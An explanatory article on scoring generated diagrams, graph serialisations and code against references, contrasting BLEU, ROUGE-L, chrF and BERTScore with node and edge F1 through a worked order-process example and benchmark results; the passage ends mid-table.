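# Scoring generated diagrams, code and graphs against a reference: what text-overlap and embedding metrics miss, and what structure-aware metrics measure

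## Structured artifacts and how they are compared with a reference

A structured artifact is an output whose meaning depends on how its parts are connected as well as on the words in them. Examples include flowcharts, business process models, software design diagrams, automated workflows, safety arguments, tables and computer programs. Language models now produce such artifacts from plain-language requests. To judge their quality, evaluators often compare each one with a reference, an artifact that people have accepted as correct for the same request. A metric is the rule that turns this comparison into a score.

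Several of the best-known metrics were developed to evaluate prose. BLEU, devised for machine translation, counts the runs of words that two texts share, and BERTScore compares numerical vectors that a neural network assigns to the words. Both are easy to apply to structured artifacts, which evaluators usually have in text form. Matejczyk and Aparício (2026), in *A Metric for Semantic Graph Matching of No-Code Workflows*, explain why this is risky. They study n8n, a platform where users build automations by connecting boxes on a canvas. It stores each automation as a JSON file. Files for the same automation can differ in the names and screen positions of the boxes. Files can also mention the same services with the same settings but route the data through different branches.

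### Nodes, edges and labels

The usual precise description of such an artifact is a graph, G = (V, E), where V is a set of nodes and E is a collection of edges. *Knossos and Ariadne* (Guo, Zhao et al., 2026) uses this description for a benchmark of 19,200 diagrams. Each node has an identifier, which only has to be unique within the diagram, and a label, which is the text a reader sees. Each edge is an ordered pair (s, t) of a source node s and a target node t, so (s, t) and (t, s) are different edges. An edge may also have a type or a label, and several edges of different types may connect the same two nodes.

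Take a shop's process for handling an order. It has five steps, which are the nodes: receive order, check stock, charge card, notify customer and ship order. Four edges give the sequence:

- receive order to check stock
- check stock to charge card
- check stock to notify customer
- charge card to ship order

### Writing a graph as text

A language model that writes text has to put the graph into a line of characters. This writing-out is called serialisation. DOT, the language of the drawing program Graphviz, is one common format, and the order process looks like this in it:

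```
digraph {
  a [label="receive order"]
  b [label="check stock"]
  c [label="charge card"]
  d [label="notify customer"]
  e [label="ship order"]
  a -> b
  b -> c
  b -> d
  c -> e
}
```

The first five lines inside the braces give each node an identifier and a label. The other four are the edges.

Many other files describe the same graph. According to Graphviz's *DOT Language*, the official grammar, `b -> {c d}` means the same as the two separate lines `b -> c` and `b -> d`. Semicolons and extra spaces make no difference, nor do quotation marks around a simple name. Mermaid, a similar language that many documentation tools can display, also separates a node's identifier from its displayed text, and Mermaid's *Flowcharts* manual shows a diagram that takes either one line or four. In Mermaid the order process can shrink to this:

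```
flowchart TD
  a[receive order] --> b[check stock]
  b --> c[charge card] --> e[ship order]
  b --> d[notify customer]
```

Many different files are correct even within one language. The nine lines inside the braces of the DOT file can go in any order, which gives 362,880 versions. The letters a to e are also arbitrary, and reassigning them among the steps multiplies that number by 120, to more than 43 million.

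Herbst, Karbevska and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Serialization*, sort these variations into three groups: the numbering or naming of the nodes; the choice of data structure and the order of its entries, which they call computational structure; and syntax, such as plain text, JSON or Python code. *Detecting Differences Is Not Understanding Structure* (2026) gives a small example in which the same structure produces texts with little in common. Four nodes joined in a ring can be written as a list of four connections (0-1, 0-3, 1-2, 2-3), as sequences of source and target nodes, or as a four-by-four grid of zeros and ones.

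Some reorderings do change the result, however. In DOT, a line that sets a default colour or shape affects only the items defined after it. In Mermaid, a styling command can refer to "link 3", meaning the fourth link in the file, so moving the lines may recolour a different arrow. These changes affect the diagram's appearance but not the underlying graph, whereas reordering the statements in a program often changes what it does. Evaluators have to decide which reorderings to treat as equivalent for each kind of artifact.

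One remedy is to rewrite every file into a single standard form before comparing. The web standards body W3C has done this for RDF, a format for publishing data as graphs. In *RDF Dataset Canonicalization and Hash Working Group*, Herman and Hogan (2023) state that two datasets R and S must have equal standard forms, C(R) and C(S), if and only if they are isomorphic, meaning that a one-to-one renaming of the nodes that lack permanent names turns one dataset into the other. The procedure may not rely on the temporary names or the line order in the input file. This goes further than tidying a JSON file, which standardises the text but leaves arbitrary node names unchanged.

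The standard *RDF Dataset Canonicalization* (Longley, 2024) describes putting a graph into standard form as easy when every node has a globally unique name. Without such names, the task involves the graph isomorphism problem, which computer scientists believe is hard in the worst case, though real data rarely comes close to that case. The more serious limitation for scoring is that a standard form shows only whether two graphs are the same, while a generated artifact is usually partly right and the evaluator wants to know how right. Comparing two standard forms line by line does not measure this reliably because, as Longley warns, one real change can alter the names that the procedure gives to other nodes, which makes the graphs look more different than they are.

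### Precision, recall and F1

The most direct measure of partial correctness is to count matching parts. Suppose the generated artifact has g parts, the reference has r parts, and m of them match. Then:

- precision = m / g, the share of generated parts that are in the reference
- recall = m / r, the share of reference parts that the model generated
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), the harmonic mean of the two, which simplifies to 2m / (g + r)

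Neither precision nor recall is enough alone. A model that drew an arrow from every step to every other step would have full recall but very poor precision, and a model that drew a single correct arrow would have full precision but very poor recall. The harmonic mean of the two stays low unless both are reasonably high.

The "parts" can be nodes or edges, and evaluators normally report the two separately. Guo and colleagues compute Node F1 after matching the generated nodes to the reference nodes, and Edge F1 on the directed edges between matched nodes. They also report a stricter version that counts an edge only if its type is also correct. An omitted edge lowers recall, and an invented edge lowers precision. A reversed edge lowers both, because the correct edge is missing and a wrong one is present.

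Scoring nodes and edges separately shows where a model's errors are. When Guo and colleagues asked models to recover the graph from pictures of diagrams, GPT-5.6 reached 96.8% on Node F1 and 81.1% on Edge F1. *SciFlow-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for generated scientific diagrams, also uses node-level and edge-level precision, recall and F1, with more emphasis on the relations.

All these counts depend on an alignment, which pairs generated nodes with reference nodes. If one artifact has "charge card" and the other has "bill the card", a person or a program has to decide whether they are the same step before any of their edges can match.

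### Invariance and sensitivity

A usable metric needs both invariance and sensitivity. Invariance means that the score stays the same under a change that does not alter the artifact's meaning. Sensitivity is how far the score falls when the artifact is damaged. Either property is easy to achieve alone. A metric that gives everything full marks is perfectly invariant, and a metric that gives zero unless two files match character for character detects any damage.

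Opitz, Parcalabescu and Frank (2020), in *AMR Similarity Metrics from Principles*, express the two demands in one formula for Abstract Meaning Representation, a notation that writes the meaning of a sentence as a graph. One of their seven principles is that metric(A, B) = 1 if and only if A and B are equivalent, so equivalent graphs must get the top score and no others may. Another is that scores should be graded between the extremes, so that replacing "enemy" with "foe" lowers the score less than replacing it with an unrelated word. They also want no hidden bias, so a metric's designers should say openly if errors in one region of the graph count for more than errors elsewhere.

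Which changes are harmless depends on the artifact. Matejczyk and Aparício treat renaming a node and reordering the file as harmless, a changed setting as a small difference, and an inserted, deleted or rewired node as a larger one. Replacing a node's type or a whole section of the workflow is more serious. Renaming is harmless in n8n because a node's type and settings determine what it does. In a simple flowchart, only the label identifies a step, so a new label is harmless only if it means the same as the old one. *WorkflowPerturb* (2026), a set of deliberately altered workflows for testing metrics, follows this second view. A workflow that has lost 30% of its steps has a target score of 0.7, and merging several steps into one also lowers the target. Rewording the descriptions does not lower it, because the structure is intact.

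Five altered versions of the order process cover the main cases:

1. Reordered lines. The nine lines inside the braces of the DOT file appear in reverse order, with the edges first.
2. Reversed edge. The edge from "check stock" to "charge card" now runs from "charge card" to "check stock".
3. Paraphrased labels. The steps read "take the order", "verify inventory", "bill the card", "inform the buyer" and "dispatch the goods". The edges are unchanged.
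4. Missing step. "Notify customer" is gone, along with the edge that led to it.
5. Swapped labels. Node b now reads "charge card" and node c reads "check stock". The edge lines are unchanged.

Reordering the lines is harmless because the graph stays the same. Paraphrasing the labels is also harmless if the reader accepts, for example, that "bill the card" means "charge card". Whether two labels mean the same thing is a judgement about language, and a metric needs some method for making it.

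The other three changes do harm. With the edge reversed, no step leads to charging the card, so an incoming order triggers a stock check and a message to the customer, but the goods never ship. With "notify customer" missing, the rest of the diagram is correct, but the customer gets no message. Swapping the labels preserves the diagram's shape and its five labels, but the shop now charges customers before checking whether it has the goods. After the swap, none of the four edges joins the same two labeled steps in the same direction as before.

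The size of a change in the file is a poor guide to how serious it is. Reversing an edge swaps two letters on one line, while the harmless paraphrase rewrites every label.

### What researchers use in practice

A systematic review from July 2026 gives the best picture of current practice for software diagrams. Rahmanian, Sami and Yu (2026), in *Large Language Models for Software Engineering Diagrams*, examined 64 peer-reviewed studies from 2023 to 2025. The studies apply language models to UML, the standard notation for software design, and to entity-relationship diagrams, which describe the contents of a database. For each type of evaluation the review lists "representative papers", in these numbers:

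| Type of evaluation | Papers listed |
|---|---|
| Precision, recall or F1 on matched elements | 12 |
| Manual or structured check of meaning | 12 |
| Human ratings with rubrics or scales | 12 |
| Validity (whether the file parses or compiles) | 8 |
| Completeness or coverage of requirements | 8 |
| Agreement between model and human grades | 3 |
| Average percentage deviation from the reference | 3 |
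| Graph edit distance | 2 |
| BLEU or embedding similarity | 2 |

These examples are not exhaustive, so they show which methods are common but not their exact shares. A paper can appear more than once. For example, De Bari and colleagues' 2024 study of class-diagram exercises is listed for validity, F1, manual checking and graph edit distance, which is the smallest total weight of the edits that turn one graph into another.

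Validity checks are popular because they are automatic and need no reference, but the review points out that they are weak evidence, since a well-formed file can still describe the wrong system. For example, all five versions of the order process are valid DOT.

Prose metrics are rare in this field. The review lists two papers for BLEU or embedding similarity (measured by cosine similarity, which compares the angle between two vectors). One is about converting pictures of diagrams into UML code, and the other is about generating written constraints to accompany a model. The review leaves out preprints and other notations such as BPMN, the main standard for business processes, so it doesn't show whether prose metrics are rare there too. Elsewhere, they are easier to find. *WorkflowPerturb* includes BLEU and BERTScore among the seven metrics it tests. *GraphInstruct* (2026), a benchmark for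 graph generation, reports versions of both so that readers can compare its results with earlier papers, but excludes them from its main score because in early experiments they mostly reflected how the text was split into tokens.

Rahmanian and colleagues found no common rules for matching elements, including how much variation in naming to tolerate, so element-level F1 can measure different things in different studies. Scoring against a single reference may also mark down a good alternative, because several designs can satisfy the same requirements. If the request for the order process had said only that the shop should keep the customer informed, a diagram that put "notify customer" after "ship order" would be just as acceptable, but one of its edges would still count as wrong. The review recommends that future benchmarks supply several valid references for each request.

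## Word-overlap scores applied to serialised structure

A word-overlap score compares two files as sequences of words or characters, without turning them back into graphs. Papineni and colleagues introduced BLEU in 2002, when the alternative was paying people to grade every translation. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn explain in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* that BLEU let developers check small changes to a system far more often than human graders could.

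### How BLEU works

BLEU counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. For each length n from 1 to 4 it computes a precision:

- p_n = matching n-grams in the generated text / all n-grams in the generated text

An n-gram can match only as many times as it occurs in the reference. This limit, known as clipping, stops a model from raising its score by repeating n-grams that match. Without it, a file containing only arrows would have perfect precision for n = 1 if the reference contained even one arrow.

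The score then combines the four precisions in a geometric mean and multiplies it by a brevity penalty, BP:

- BLEU = BP × (p_1 × p_2 × p_3 × p_4)^(1/4)
- BP = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise

Here c is the length of the generated text and r the length of the reference, both in tokens. The penalty is a rough substitute for recall. Scores run from 0 to 1, though most papers multiply them by 100.

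In machine translation, evaluators normally add up BLEU's counts over a whole test set before dividing. On a single short file, one of the four precisions can easily be zero, which makes the score zero unless the evaluator applies smoothing, a small correction to zero counts. *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (Post, 2018) points out that BLEU is a family of metrics with settings for smoothing, the number of references and tokenisation.

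### BLEU on the order process

The DOT file for the shop's order process can serve as the reference. If each word, identifier, arrow, brace, bracket, equals sign and quotation mark counts as one token, and line breaks are ignored, the file has 60 tokens. It therefore has 59 runs of two tokens, 58 of three and 57 of four.

With the nine inner lines in reverse order, all 60 single tokens still match. The mismatches occur where one line meets the next, and they leave 53 of 59 runs of two, 46 of 58 runs of three and 36 of 57 runs of four. The geometric mean is 81.9. The same calculation for all five altered versions, beside the F1 on edges for a reader who accepts the paraphrases, gives:

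| Change | Effect on the process | p_1 | p_2 | p_3 | p_4 | BLEU | Edge F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordered lines | None | 60/60 | 53/59 | 46/58 | 36/57 | 81.9 | 100 |
| Reversed edge | Goods never ship | 60/60 | 56/59 | 55/58 | 52/57 | 95.2 | 75 |
| Paraphrased labels | None | 52/64 | 46/63 | 40/62 | 34/61 | 68.0 | 100 |
| Missing step | Customer gets no message | 48/48 | 46/47 | 44/46 | 41/45 | 74.8 | 86 |
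| Swapped labels | Shop charges before checking stock | 60/60 | 59/59 | 58/58 | 55/57 | 99.1 | 0 |

The only version with no correct edge gets the highest BLEU score, and a correct diagram in different words gets the lowest. The missing step lowers the score considerably, but almost entirely through the brevity penalty. Without the penalty, that version would score 96.1.

### ROUGE-L, chrF and Levenshtein distance

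Three other overlap scores often appear beside BLEU. ROUGE-L, which was developed to evaluate summaries, finds the longest sequence of tokens that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. It divides the length of that sequence by the length of each text to get a precision and a recall, then combines the two. With the edge reversed, the longest shared sequence still contains 58 of the 60 tokens, so the score is 96.7.

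chrF works on runs of characters, usually from one to six, so "ship" gets partial credit against "shipping". Popović (2017), in *CHRF++*, recommends giving recall twice the weight of precision. Her extended version, chrF++, adds single words and pairs of words, which slightly improved agreement with human ratings of translations.

Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other, so lower is better. Reversing the edge gives a distance of only 2, while replacing the label "check stock" with "verify inventory" gives at least 5, because the new label is five characters longer.

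All three scores depend on the order of the text, so they also penalise harmless reordering.

### Why the scores go wrong

One cause is that BLEU compares runs of at most four tokens. In the line that defines node b, four punctuation and keyword tokens separate the identifier `b` from the first word of its label, so no run of four contains both. Swapping two labels therefore breaks only two of the 57 runs of four, both of which span a line break. The edges are even further from the labels they depend on. A program has to look up both identifiers elsewhere in the file to tell that `b -> c` means "check stock, then charge card", and BLEU does not do this.

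Callison-Burch and colleagues found the opposite problem in translations, where BLEU is too tolerant of reordering even though word order carries meaning. BLEU accounts for word order only through n-grams longer than one word, so a translation can be cut wherever two neighbouring words do not match the reference, and the pieces can be shuffled without lowering the score. For a translation of 18 tokens with 10 matching pairs, they counted (18 − 10)! = 40,320 such arrangements, most of them nonsense. In a DOT file, BLEU is too strict because it penalises changes in the order of these lines, which carries no meaning.

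Shared boilerplate also inflates the scores. Of the 60 tokens in the order process, 37 are keywords or punctuation, 13 are node identifiers and 10 are words in labels. A file for an unrelated process with five steps in a straight line (open ticket, assign engineer, find fault, write patch, close ticket) shares no label word with the reference, but still scores 60.9 if it uses the letters a to e as node identifiers. CrystalBLEU, a later variant for program code, addresses this by ignoring n-grams common to most files in a language.

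BLEU also treats the arbitrary node identifiers like any other word. Renaming nodes a to e as 1 to 5 throughout the correct file reduces its score to 57.4, below the score of the unrelated process.

Finally, word-overlap scores weight all tokens equally, so a missing quotation mark lowers the score as much as an arrow that points to the wrong node. Callison-Burch and colleagues made the same criticism for translation, where leaving out an important word lowers the score no more than leaving out "the".

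Tokenisation also changes the scores. If tokens are separated only at spaces, `[label="check` becomes one token and the order process shrinks to 30 tokens. This puts each identifier next to its label, so the version with swapped labels falls from 99.1 to 82.1, which is an improvement. But the reordered file no longer shares any run of four tokens with the reference, so its BLEU without smoothing is 0. For translations, Post found differences of up to 1.8 points between common settings, more than many papers report as progress. Text that mixes words with symbols can be much more sensitive. *Code to Comment "Translation"* (2020), a study of automatically written comments for programs, gives an example in which a change in tokenisation moves one version of BLEU by more than 15 points and another by nearly 40.

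### Putting the text in a standard order first

An obvious fix is to rewrite both files by the same rules before scoring them. For the order process, a short program could sort the nodes alphabetically by label, number them from 1 in that order, and sort the edges by the numbers of their source and target. This is straightforward unless two nodes share a label, which brings back the harder naming problem that the W3C's procedure for RDF is meant to solve.

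| Change | BLEU on the original file | BLEU after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Reordered lines | 81.9 | 100 |
| Identifiers changed to numbers | 57.4 | 100 |
| Reversed edge | 95.2 | 95.2 |
| Paraphrased labels | 68.0 | 54.4 |
| Missing step | 74.8 | 69.6 |
| Swapped labels | 99.1 | 87.6 |
| Unrelated process | 60.9 | 55.4 |

The rewriting removes the penalty for reordering and renaming, so it is worth doing before reporting an overlap score. It does little to help the score detect harmful changes. The diagram with the reversed edge scores the same as before, and a diagram with every edge wrong still scores 87.6.

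Paraphrases score worse because rewording a label can change its place in the alphabetical order. "Check stock" is second and "verify inventory" is last, so the nodes get different numbers and the text of every edge changes. The correct diagram with reworded labels now scores slightly below the unrelated process. Longley warns of the same effect in the RDF standard. To avoid it, a program must decide which steps correspond before numbering them, and it can then compare the edges directly.

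### Overlap scores and graph scores on generated diagrams

Garg, Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Text2Arch*, report overlap and graph metrics for the same outputs. They built a dataset of 75,127 architecture diagrams from research papers, each with a description and DOT code, and tested how well models could write the code from the description. They compared several systems, including DiagramAgent, a group of cooperating AI agents from *From Words to Structured Visuals* (2024). That paper had evaluated diagram code with ROUGE-L, chrF, edit distance and CodeBLEU, which adds comparisons of program syntax and data flow to BLEU.

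On the 7,043 test diagrams, DiagramAgent beat GPT-4o on all four of these text scores. Its ROUGE-L was higher, at 42.2 against 30.8, and its average edit distance was lower, at 680 against 730. But its F1 for edges was only 24.8 against GPT-4o's 44.6, and it also scored lower on nodes. GPT-4o's own grades of the outputs, from 0 to 5, agreed with the graph scores, though the outputs it graded included its own.

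Formatting may explain part of this reversal. DiagramAgent writes TikZ, another drawing language, and Garg and colleagues had GPT-4o convert its output to DOT. The conversion prompt required numbered nodes and no layout settings, while the prompt for generating DOT directly left both choices open.

In the same work, Garg and colleagues compared three automatic ways of extracting code from a picture, using DOT code they wrote by hand for 99 diagrams as the reference. GPT-4o alone got an edge F1 of 31.2. A pipeline of an object detector and a text reader got 8.3, yet it did better than GPT-4o on every text score. The third method, in which GPT-4o corrected the pipeline's output, reached an edge F1 of 51.7, but its edit distance was 620, compared with 422 for the pipeline alone, where lower is better. Choosing by edit distance would therefore have selected the pipeline, which got almost all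 the connections wrong.

The two kinds of score sometimes agree. Garg and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on their dataset, and it came first on both ROUGE-L and edge F1 for the 99 hand-coded diagrams.

### The Olympiad-geometry benchmark

Geometry figures are harder to score because the relations that matter (a point lying on a circle, two lines meeting at a right angle) may not appear in the code as explicit connections. In *Solving Is Not Drawing*, Peng, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 954 competition problems, each with a solution and a human-drawn figure in Asymptote, a programming language for technical drawings. They asked five models to write Asymptote code for each figure, once from the problem alone and once with the full solution as well.

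Besides BLEU, chrF++, CodeBLEU and ROUGE-L, they measured how often the code compiled and how far the rendered image was from the reference on LPIPS, which compares images through the internal features of a neural network. They also had GPT-5.4-mini compare each pair of images as a judge. The results with the solution supplied were:

| Model | BLEU | chrF++ | CodeBLEU | ROUGE-L | LPIPS (lower is better) | Judge (0–100) | Compiled (%) |
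|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.1 | 33.8 | 17.7 | 24.9 | 47.9 | 50.8 | 30.9 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 18.5 | 35.7 | 17.1 | 22.4 | 54.0 | 37.9 | 21.7 |
| GLM 5.1 | 17.8 | 35.1 | 16.4 | 22.6 | 50.8 | 44.2 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 16.6 | 30.5 | 14.8 | 24.8 | 52.6 | 42.6 | 59.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.7 | 34.7 | 15.1 | 20.2 | 50.6 | 49.5 | 27.6 |

Kimi K2.5 ranks first on BLEU and both image measures, but the order below it changes between them. GPT-5.4-mini is second on BLEU and first on chrF++, but last on LPIPS, on compile rate and when judged by its own model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is last on BLEU and ROUGE-L but second on both image measures. The overlap scores also rank models differently from one another. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is last on chrF++ and nearly first on ROUGE-L.

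Supplying the solution raised BLEU and lowered the judge's score for all five models. For GPT-5.4-mini, BLEU rose from 16.8 to 18.5 while the judge's score fell from 46.4 to 37.9. Peng and colleagues conclude that the extra text brings the code closer to the reference without making the figure more accurate. LPIPS, however, improved slightly for four of the five models.

These rankings are rough. The BLEU scores differ by only a few points, each model drew each figure once, and the judge could compare only figures that rendered, so it graded a different set of problems for each model. Peng and colleagues treat the overlap scores as coarse indicators, noting that a high score may come from shared boilerplate and that a correct figure may score badly because its code uses different drawing functions.

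### What overlap scores are still good for

Overlap scores need no parser or node matching, and they run fast enough that *TensorBLEU* (2025) computes BLEU for individual sentences while a model is still training. They can also be computed for files that do not compile. In the geometry benchmark, nearly two thirds of the outputs did not compile, so they had no image to compare.

Word-overlap scores are also reproducible if evaluators publish the settings. Post's program SacreBLEU does its own tokenisation and prints a short line recording every setting. Two scores with identical lines are comparable. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (2021), a review of 769 translation papers, found that authors often left this line out. For structured artifacts, the record would also have to include the serialisation and any sorting or renaming.

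Word-overlap scores are best at detecting changed wording. This helps when the exact text matters, such as when a label has to repeat a term from a regulation or the name of a database field. Computing the overlap on the labels of already matched nodes is more informative than computing it on the whole file, where punctuation dilutes the score.

Word-overlap scores are also safer for comparing versions of one system than for comparing different kinds of system. In a 2005 evaluation of Arabic-to-English translation, Callison-Burch and colleagues found that BLEU explained 87% of the variation in human ratings of adequacy among six similar automatic systems. Adding a seventh entry, which people had helped to edit, reduced that to 14%. Human graders ranked that entry first, but BLEU ranked it sixth.

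## Embedding scores applied to serialised structure

Word-overlap scores treat "check stock" and "verify inventory" as entirely different. Embedding scores avoid this by comparing vectors instead of spellings. An encoder, which is a neural network trained on large amounts of text, converts text into lists of numbers called embeddings. Texts with similar meanings tend to get vectors that point in similar directions, and the usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between them:

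- cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (|x| × |y|)

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. BERTScore applies it to individual tokens, while other methods apply it once to the whole text.

### How BERTScore works

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, give the example of a reference that reads "people like foreign cars". BLEU prefers "people like visiting places abroad" to "consumers prefer imported cars", because the first shares more words with the reference. BERTScore instead gives partial credit for words that are close in meaning. For a reference of r tokens and a generated text of g tokens, it works as follows:

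1. The encoder assigns a vector to every token in both texts. The vectors are contextual, so the same word gets a different vector in different surroundings.
2. The program computes the cosine for every pair of tokens, which fills a table of r rows and g columns.
3. Recall is the average, over the r reference tokens, of the highest cosine in each row.
4. Precision is the average, over the g generated tokens, of the highest cosine in each column.
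5. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

With invented cosines, the comparison of "receive order" with "take the order" might look like this:

| | take | the | order |
|---|---|---|---|
| receive | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| order | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Recall is (0.8 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.85. Precision is lower, at (0.8 + 0.3 + 0.9) / 3 = 0.67, because "the" has no good partner. F1 is 0.75. The matching is greedy: the program chooses each token's best partner separately, so several tokens can share one partner. BLEU's clipping, by contrast, limits how often a word can match.

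Embedding scores work well for prose. Zhang and colleagues found that BERTScore agreed with human ratings of individual translated sentences better than BLEU did in all 14 directions tested between English and seven other languages. For German to English, its rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.55, compared with 0.42 for BLEU.

One of BERTScore's two optional adjustments gives more weight to rare tokens. A token's weight is the negative logarithm of the share of reference texts that contain it, so a token in all of them has a weight of about zero. In a test set of DOT files, this greatly reduces the weight of most of the boilerplate that inflates BLEU. But the arrow is also in every file, and identifiers such as `a` and `b` are in most of them, so the lines that define the edges lose nearly all their weight too.

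The other adjustment stretches the scale, because even unrelated sentences have fairly similar vectors and raw scores therefore crowd near the top. Zhang and colleagues estimated a baseline b by averaging the score over a million random sentence pairs, and they rescale each score s to (s − b) / (1 − b). In a sample on PyPI's *PyTorch implementation of BERT score*, the download page for their software, an F1 of 0.959 becomes 0.759. This implies a baseline of about 0.83, so a raw score of 0.83 means roughly that two texts are no more alike than two random sentences. Rescaling makes scores easier to read but doesn't change how the outputs rank.

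### One vector for the whole text

Sentence-BERT, which Reimers and Gurevych introduced in 2019, produces a single fixed-length vector for a whole sentence or passage. The score is the cosine similarity between the generated text's vector and the reference's. CLIPScore uses the same idea to compare a picture with a caption.

Whole-text cosine is fast for searching large collections because each text needs encoding only once. But it gives no precision or recall, so a low score does not show whether the generated artifact left something out or added something wrong. It also represents all the nodes, edges and punctuation with a single vector, so reversing an edge may barely change the score.

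### The order process without context

BERTScore has no rule that two matched tokens must connect to the same neighbours. Removing the context shows how much this matters. Suppose every word had one fixed vector wherever it appeared. Two copies of a token would then have a cosine of 1. Suppose also that a synonym or closely related word scores 0.8 and any other best match scores 0.3. With the same 60 tokens as before, the shop's order process gives these results:

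| Change | Effect on the process | BLEU | BERTScore without context | Edge F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordered lines | None | 81.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Reversed edge | Goods never ship | 95.2 | 100 | 75 |
| Paraphrased labels | None | 68.0 | 95.3 | 100 |
| Missing step | Customer gets no message | 74.8 | 97.6 | 86 |
| Swapped labels | Shop charges before checking stock | 99.1 | 100 | 0 |
| Unrelated process | Entirely different | 60.9 | 88.3 | 0 |

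The paraphrase's score rises from 68.0 to 95.3, and reordering the lines no longer lowers the score. But the unrelated process's score rises by just as much, and the versions with the reversed edge and the swapped labels get the maximum score because both files contain the same tokens as the reference. Choosing higher values for synonyms would raise the paraphrase's score further but wouldn't lower the score of either damaged version.

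The missing step lowers the score only slightly because most of its tokens have copies elsewhere. Of the 12 tokens that disappear, only "notify", "customer" and the two uses of `d` are left without an exact match. Extra edges don't lower the score. A file with arrows from every step to every other step would score 100 because every token in it has a copy in the reference, but only four of its 20 edges are correct, so its edge F1 would be 33.

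### How much context restores

Real BERTScore uses context, which can distinguish some of these cases. Zhang and colleagues argue that contextual vectors capture differences in order, such as "A because B" versus "B because A". In a DOT file, `b` can have a different vector before an arrow than after one.

Even if the embeddings recorded these roles perfectly, reversing the edge would barely lower the score. The reference contains `b -> c`, and the damaged file contains `c -> b`. The new source `c` can match the `c` in the reference's `c -> e`, and the new target `b` can match the `b` in `a -> b`. When matching runs from the reference to the damaged file, the source `b` can match the `b` in `b -> d`, and only the target `c` has no partner with the same role.

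Averaging then shrinks any remaining difference. If the best match for that one token fell from 1 to 0.8, recall would fall by a third of a percentage point. Swapping two labels affects more tokens, but if all four label words fell to 0.8, the score would drop by only 1.3 points. The score could reflect the full error only if the encoder carried the meaning of "charge card" from the line that defines the node into each edge that mentions it.

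The nearest published test uses ordinary sentences. Zhang and colleagues took 667 examples from PAWS, a dataset of sentence pairs made by swapping words, such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". They measured how often a metric scores a true paraphrase above a pair with different meanings, where 0.5 is what guessing would achieve:

| Metric | Ordinary question pairs | Word-swapped pairs |
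|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.707 | 0.527 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.740 | 0.536 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.761 | 0.685 |

Context clearly helps, since BLEU and ROUGE-L fall almost to chance and BERTScore does not. BERTScore still gets nearly a third of the comparisons wrong, even though the sentences are short and the swapped words make up much of the text. A reversed edge makes up a much smaller part of a serialised diagram.

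Serialised structure also differs from most of the text the encoder was trained on. RoBERTa-large, the default for English, was trained mainly on books, news and web pages, and Zhang and colleagues chose which of its layers to use by checking agreement with human ratings of translations. CodeBERTScore, a variant for programs, replaces it with an encoder trained on source code.

### Long files and extra spaces

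BERTScore's default encoder, RoBERTa, can process only 510 tokens of text, and the software cuts off the rest. This particularly affects diagrams because many files list all the nodes before the edges. With the token count used for the order process, a diagram of 50 steps with two-word labels and 60 edges has 633 tokens. The first 510 include every node but only 19 complete edges, so the other 41 could all be wrong without affecting the score. A real file reaches the limit sooner because RoBERTa splits less common words into several tokens.

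Indentation causes a smaller problem. RoBERTa's tokeniser adds tokens for repeated spaces, so two JSON files with the same content can get different scores if one is indented more deeply. The package page on PyPI recommends collapsing repeated spaces before scoring and using an encoder such as XLNet for longer texts. It also recommends publishing the settings line that the program prints, which records the encoder, the layer and whether rarity weights or rescaling were used.

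### Opposites that score as similar

Nikiema, Djiré and colleagues (2025), in *How Small Transformation Expose the Weakness of Semantic Similarity Measures*, tested 18 similarity measures on small, controlled changes to text and code. The text came from short descriptions of programming tasks on the question site Stack Overflow. They replaced words with synonyms or antonyms, added or removed a negation, shuffled the words, or translated the description into French. They also paired unrelated descriptions. People checked a sample of 163 pairs of each kind. The embedding measures gave these average scores:

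| Measure | Synonyms | Negation | Antonyms | Shuffled words | French translation | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Sentence-BERT (MiniLM) | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| Sentence-BERT (MPNet) | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.03 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.07 |
| Universal Sentence Encoder | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.17 |

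Four of the five measures scored a negated description as closer to the original than a version reworded with synonyms. BERTScore also scored a version with antonyms above the one with synonyms. When Nikiema and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate similarity directly, it gave 0.72 for synonyms, 0.29 for negation and 0.25 for antonyms.

The whole-text measures are much better at recognising unrelated text, which they score at 0.17 or less. BERTScore gives it 0.82, close to the baseline of 0.83 for random sentences. If Nikiema and colleagues used the default encoder, rescaling with that baseline would bring this score to about zero, but negation and antonyms would still score higher (about 0.70) than synonyms (about 0.53).

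Part of the reason is that negation usually changes one or two words, while the synonym tool changed many more. BLEU, which measures only text overlap, shows the same pattern, with 0.79 for negation and 0.44 for synonyms. The test therefore shows that the amount of changed text can affect a score more than the change in meaning does, as it did when BLEU scored the reversed edge above the paraphrased labels. It does not prove that the encoders would score opposites as more similar than synonyms if the edits were the same size.

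The tests on code are closer to this situation. Nikiema and colleagues started from working solutions to programming problems and made two kinds of altered copy, with 561 pairs of each. One kind kept the program's behaviour, for example by renaming variables or adding code that never runs. The other changed the behaviour through small edits, such as turning a plus into a minus. They ran test cases to confirm which copies still worked. The cosine between whole-program embeddings was then:

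| Encoder | Same behaviour | Changed behaviour | Unrelated program |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.966 |
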